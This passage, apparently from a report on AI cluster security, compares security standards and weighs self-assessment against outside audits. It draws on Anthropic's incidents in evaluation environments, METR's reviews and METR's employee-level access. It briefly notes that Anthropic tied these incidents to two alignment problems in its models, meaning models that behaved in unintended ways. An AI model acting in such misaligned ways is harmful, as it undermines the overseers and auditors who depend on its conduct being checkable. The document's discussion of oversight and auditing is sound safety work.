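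| Standard | What it demands of a cluster | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Security levels 1 to 5 | Protection of weights against a chosen strength of attacker | Most harm to other tenants, and outages |
| Supercomputing guidance | Separate zones and a baseline of controls | Separation of tenants within a zone |
| Kubernetes hardening guides | Safe settings for pods, accounts, networks and logs | GPU drivers, direct memory traffic, Slurm |
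| Laboratory commitments | Blocked egress, stronger sandboxes, fewer standing privileges | Pass marks and proof |

The example platform could sensibly combine the Kubernetes benchmark for settings, NIST's zones for the layout and a RAND level for choosing the attacker. The five tests are still necessary. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored the RAND report, yet his company built the environment that had the open connection, and Anthropic hadn't checked it either.

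### Self-assessment or outside audit

The argument for self-assessment is that staff can probe a boundary every five minutes, while an auditor may come once a year. Staff also know where the old systems and forgotten exceptions are. Anthropic found its first three incidents within about a day by searching its own records. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) offers some help with self-assessment, though they caution that it doesn't replace expert advice.

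Outside auditors also create risk, because they hold sensitive information and attackers target them. Besides the stolen API key, METR reported that attackers systematically probed its public systems in May 2026 and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR says its safeguards include security tests and audits at least once a year, and automated workflows that escalate alerts left unresolved after 12 hours. The example platform escalates a serious alert after ten minutes, so it should monitor an auditor's accounts itself.

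The main weakness of self-assessment is that people who overlooked something when building a system may overlook it again when checking it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work. Most teams had met them by early summer. The company later found that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those in partners' environments, where the incidents happened.

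A company may also judge its own failures too leniently. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models. On 31 August it added that they reflected two alignment problems, and in September, after closer study, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. Anthropic made these corrections itself, which counts in its favour, but for about a month outsiders had only its first account.

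An outside review is limited by what the reviewers can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also had only partial access to company data for its report on the Hugging Face intrusion, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

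Anthropic has since offered better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October the company gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The METR employees may publish without approval, and Anthropic may redact only narrow categories such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material the company removed and whether it agrees with the removal. The heavily redacted November report came from an earlier, separate arrangement, so it doesn't show how the new terms work in practice.

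Security practitioners disagree about how much this will achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls it exactly the kind of oversight people have asked for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replies that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell's objection applies most strongly to a general claim that a company is safe, but even two people could repeat the five tests above on one cluster.

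An auditor that depends on a client for income may also hesitate to fail it. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee, but AI companies give it model access and usage credits, which it also uses for its own research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Self-assessment is enough for a platform that holds only its owner's ordinary experiments, if someone outside the platform team runs the tests. A platform that holds customers' data or unreleased weights also needs an outside audit, because other people would bear part of the loss from a break-in and can't check the boundaries themselves. An outside team could audit the example platform once a year, alongside the internal tests. The auditors should choose which jobs to start from and ask for a list of every environment, including those that partners run. At Anthropic,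 just gathering records for an outsider exposed a gap that the internal review had missed.

The auditors' access should be read-only by default and expire when the audit ends. In the assumed-compromise test, they should get only the permissions of the job they start from. An auditor with standing administrator rights on both clusters would recreate the path between them that the separate credentials were meant to remove.
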